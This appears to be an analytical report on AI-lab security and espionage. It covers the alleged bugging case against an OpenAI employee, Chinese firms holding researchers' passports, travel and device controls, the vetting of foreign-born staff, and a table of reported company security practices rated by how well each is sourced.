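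Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises that account. Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Around 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television. The company concluded that someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and put it there about two days earlier, and that its contents were encrypted. Cameras had filmed Alfozan on several dates near the room, which he had no permission to use. Prosecutors say he returned on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, they allege, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet, his ID and a similar recorder.

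Uren (2026), in *OpenAI's Kazoo-Grade Spying Incident*, identifies the equipment as a small $13.90 circuit board with a microphone, camera and Wi-Fi, and calls the alleged attempt almost comically amateur. Prosecutors also allege that Alfozan used his wife's personal ChatGPT account to research how to build a device that records continuously.

Prosecutors say in a court filing that a member of the Saudi royal family was trying to recruit Alfozan for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia, and that the two often exchanged messages on WhatsApp. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) reports that on 19 October a judge ordered him to stay in custody because of concern about those ties. His lawyers dispute that he is likely to flee.

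Prosecutors and the defence also disagree about the departure of Alfozan's family from the United States after his arrest. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports the prosecutors' claim that a Saudi military official bought the tickets. 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Wall Street Journal's, gives the defence's answer that the official is a brother-in-law of Alfozan's wife and that she left because of her visa. It also reports that Alfozan entered his plea on 6 November. The single charge, intercepting spoken communications, carries up to five years in prison and a fine of $250,000.

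That charge doesn't require prosecutors to show that he was working for a government. Officials say the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to the Associated Press. A job offer from a Saudi royal could explain why someone would want such recordings, but it isn't evidence that the royal asked for them.

If the allegations are true, the recorder was already behind the television, so strict rules for phones and laptops, such as leaving phones outside the room, would not have prevented the recording. The company needs locks that keep unauthorised employees out and regular searches of the room. OpenAI apparently found the recorder within about two days, which limited what it could capture.

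AsiaOne reports that Alfozan allegedly used an internal AI tool to search for documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and find out which of them were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Anyone with an executive's itinerary could prepare as the DarkHotel attackers did, so companies should treat travel plans as sensitive and keep them out of search tools open to all employees.

### Passports and travel warnings in China

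Chinese controls restrict employees' travel rather than their devices. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* dates the first publicly reported case to March 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's R1 surprised the industry, when DeepSeek employees began handing in their passports. The Decoder also reports that they could no longer travel freely outside China.

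In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that the practice of having researchers give their passports to their employer had spread to senior researchers at other private AI companies. It cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot AI, another leading developer, had commented publicly by that evening. Employers sometimes present the request as company policy and sometimes as government guidance, so a researcher who objects may not know whether the employer or the state made the decision. The Next Web calls the arrangement an informal exit ban without court review.

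Employers justify the request by saying that a researcher's work may give access to state or commercial secrets. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had other reasons for warning leading AI entrepreneurs against travelling to the United States. Officials feared that travellers might leak technical information, that American companies might acquire valuable intellectual property, or that the United States might detain executives to gain diplomatic leverage.

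China probably also wants to keep talent at home, though observers have inferred this from its other policies. In April 2026 several government agencies told AI companies, including Moonshot AI and ByteDance, to refuse American investment unless they had clearance. Beijing also blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus. The Next Web describes the passport rules as part of the same effort to keep people, money and companies in China.

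It is harder to judge whether the policy works. The Next Web reports that the movement of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, but most of that period came before DeepSeek's staff handed in their passports, so the fall can't be credited to the policy. The controls will also become harder to enforce as they extend from a few DeepSeek employees to several thousand researchers.

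### Restricting the traveller or the device

A passport rule and a loaner device both reduce what a foreign government can learn from a trip. They work against different risks:

| Risk | Keeping the researcher's passport | Restricting the researcher's devices |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign border officer copies a phone | Prevents it, because the researcher never travels | A loaner limits the copy to what the trip required |
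| Malware arrives through a foreign hotel's network | Prevents it | Limits which accounts and files the malware can reach |
| A foreign government detains or questions the researcher | Prevents it | No help |
| The researcher takes a job abroad | Makes it much harder | No help |
| Spyware infects the researcher's phone at home | No help | A hardened phone and separate work accounts reduce the damage |
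| The researcher sends files to a foreign contact online | No help | The employer can block or record transfers from a work device |

China's approach protects knowledge that device rules can't, because a researcher with an empty laptop still remembers how a model works and can explain it in conversation. This protection matters most for algorithmic insights.

Attackers can target researchers who aren't traveling, as Operation Triangulation and the Coruna attacks showed, so a company that holds every researcher's passport still needs hardened phones and limits on its servers. None of the reports describes what devices DeepSeek's researchers use or how the company protects them, so the passport rule isn't enough to judge its security as a whole.

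Passport rules also burden researchers more than loaner devices do. With loaners, the employer pays for the devices and the staff to prepare them, and the traveller puts up with some inconvenience. Under a passport rule, the researcher may lose holidays, family visits and the chance to work elsewhere. Someone who can't leave may also come to resent the employer, which could make them easier for a foreign intelligence service to recruit.

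An American company can take less restrictive steps to reduce the risk from a trip, such as sending a colleague with less sensitive knowledge or holding the meeting by video. For a private holiday, it can block the employee's work accounts until they return. These measures don't stop an employee from revealing what they know, but they let the employee decide whether to travel.

### Foreign-born staff, recruitment and conferences

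Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. A rule that treats foreign travel or foreign relatives as suspicious would therefore affect many of the people American AI companies most want to hire.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. Its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June, but could impose a similar one on another model.

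If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national in California, American law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's country. At an AI company, a foreign employee could obtain controlled technology from an internal model's answers as well as from stored files. Just Security recommends recording employees' questions to such models and the answers. If employees work on a remote development server, the company could keep these records centrally, whichever laptop they use.

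The Information reported that officials had also considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models. A June executive order omitted the idea after the industry objected. The argument for a ban is that a government can pressure its citizens abroad, or their families at home, and a company may not be able to detect it. Just Security counters that a ban would push researchers towards foreign competitors, including China, which actively recruits them.

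The Alfozan and Ding cases do little to settle this argument, because two cases are too few to compare the risk from foreign nationals with the risk from other employees. Both men are foreign nationals, but at a hypothetical company where half the engineers were foreign nationals, two engineers chosen at random would both be foreign one time in four. A bar on foreign nationals would also miss American employees whom a foreign service had bribed or blackmailed.

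Just Security proposes checks that depend on what an employee can access. Most staff would be checked only for immigration status and against government watch lists. Those who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous capabilities would also answer questions about their foreign contacts, and the few who could move model weights would face the closest scrutiny. The same reasoning supports giving dedicated workstations to the few people who administer the most sensitive systems.

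California law complicates such checks. An employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the nature of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't go to the candidate. Just Security suggests that the government could do the sensitive part of the check and send the company only a recommendation, though the candidate would then find it harder to correct a mistake.

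Existing rules for defence technology allow companies to screen foreign employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, including regular trips there. If AI companies copied this, a researcher who visited their parents in China every year might face more questions than a colleague who never went. Some employees might then hide trips or travel with their usual devices. To encourage employees to report every trip, a company should give those who do a loaner device, and should look for other evidence before restricting their access.

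Conferences pose a similar choice. Researchers attend them to present work, meet collaborators and look for jobs, and many of the people they meet come from China. Just Security cites a count in which 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had earned their first degree there. The Next Web warns that the passport rule makes international collaboration harder, but gives no figures for missed conferences or lost recruits.

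Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, says that a spy's approach may begin at a conference, with a business introduction or over a drink, long before anyone asks for secrets. Training can help employees notice when a new acquaintance keeps asking about sensitive work, and a loaner device that holds only the finished slides protects a researcher's other files. With both precautions in place, a ban on attending conferences is hard to justify for most researchers.

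### The reported rules and how well they are supported

| Company | Rule or practice | Date of report | Strength of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Allowlisting on employees' devices | May 2025 | Published by the company |
| Anthropic | Only managed devices can sign in to systems with model weights; sensitive operations require an approved network location | February 2026 | Published by the company |
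| Anthropic | Strict vetting and monitoring for insider risk | November 2026 | Company statement to the Financial Times, without details |
| OpenAI | Strict access controls on separate repositories for much of its most sensitive work | November 2026 | Company statement to Reuters |
| OpenAI | Compartmented projects, offline computers, fingerprint scans and blocked outgoing connections | July 2025 | Financial Times, unnamed sources; OpenAI described the changes as part of a wider investment in security |
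| OpenAI | Advice to avoid company logos outside and clear whiteboards | October 2026 | Wall Street Journal, unnamed sources |
| OpenAI | Walled-off office areas and turnstiles | November 2026 | Financial Times, an unnamed source |
| Google | Automated monitoring of employees' activity, in use since 2018 | October 2026 | The Korea Daily, in an article based partly on the Wall Street Journal |
| Meta | Superintelligence Lab building closed to other staff | November 2026 | Financial Times, an unnamed source |
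| Unnamed American AI companies | Privacy screens on public transport | October 2026 | The Korea Daily only, in an article with errors |
| DeepSeek | Employees hand in their passports | March 2025 | News reports; no public comment from the company on the wider controls |
| Other private Chinese AI companies | Senior researchers hand in their passports | May 2026 | Bloomberg, unnamed sources |
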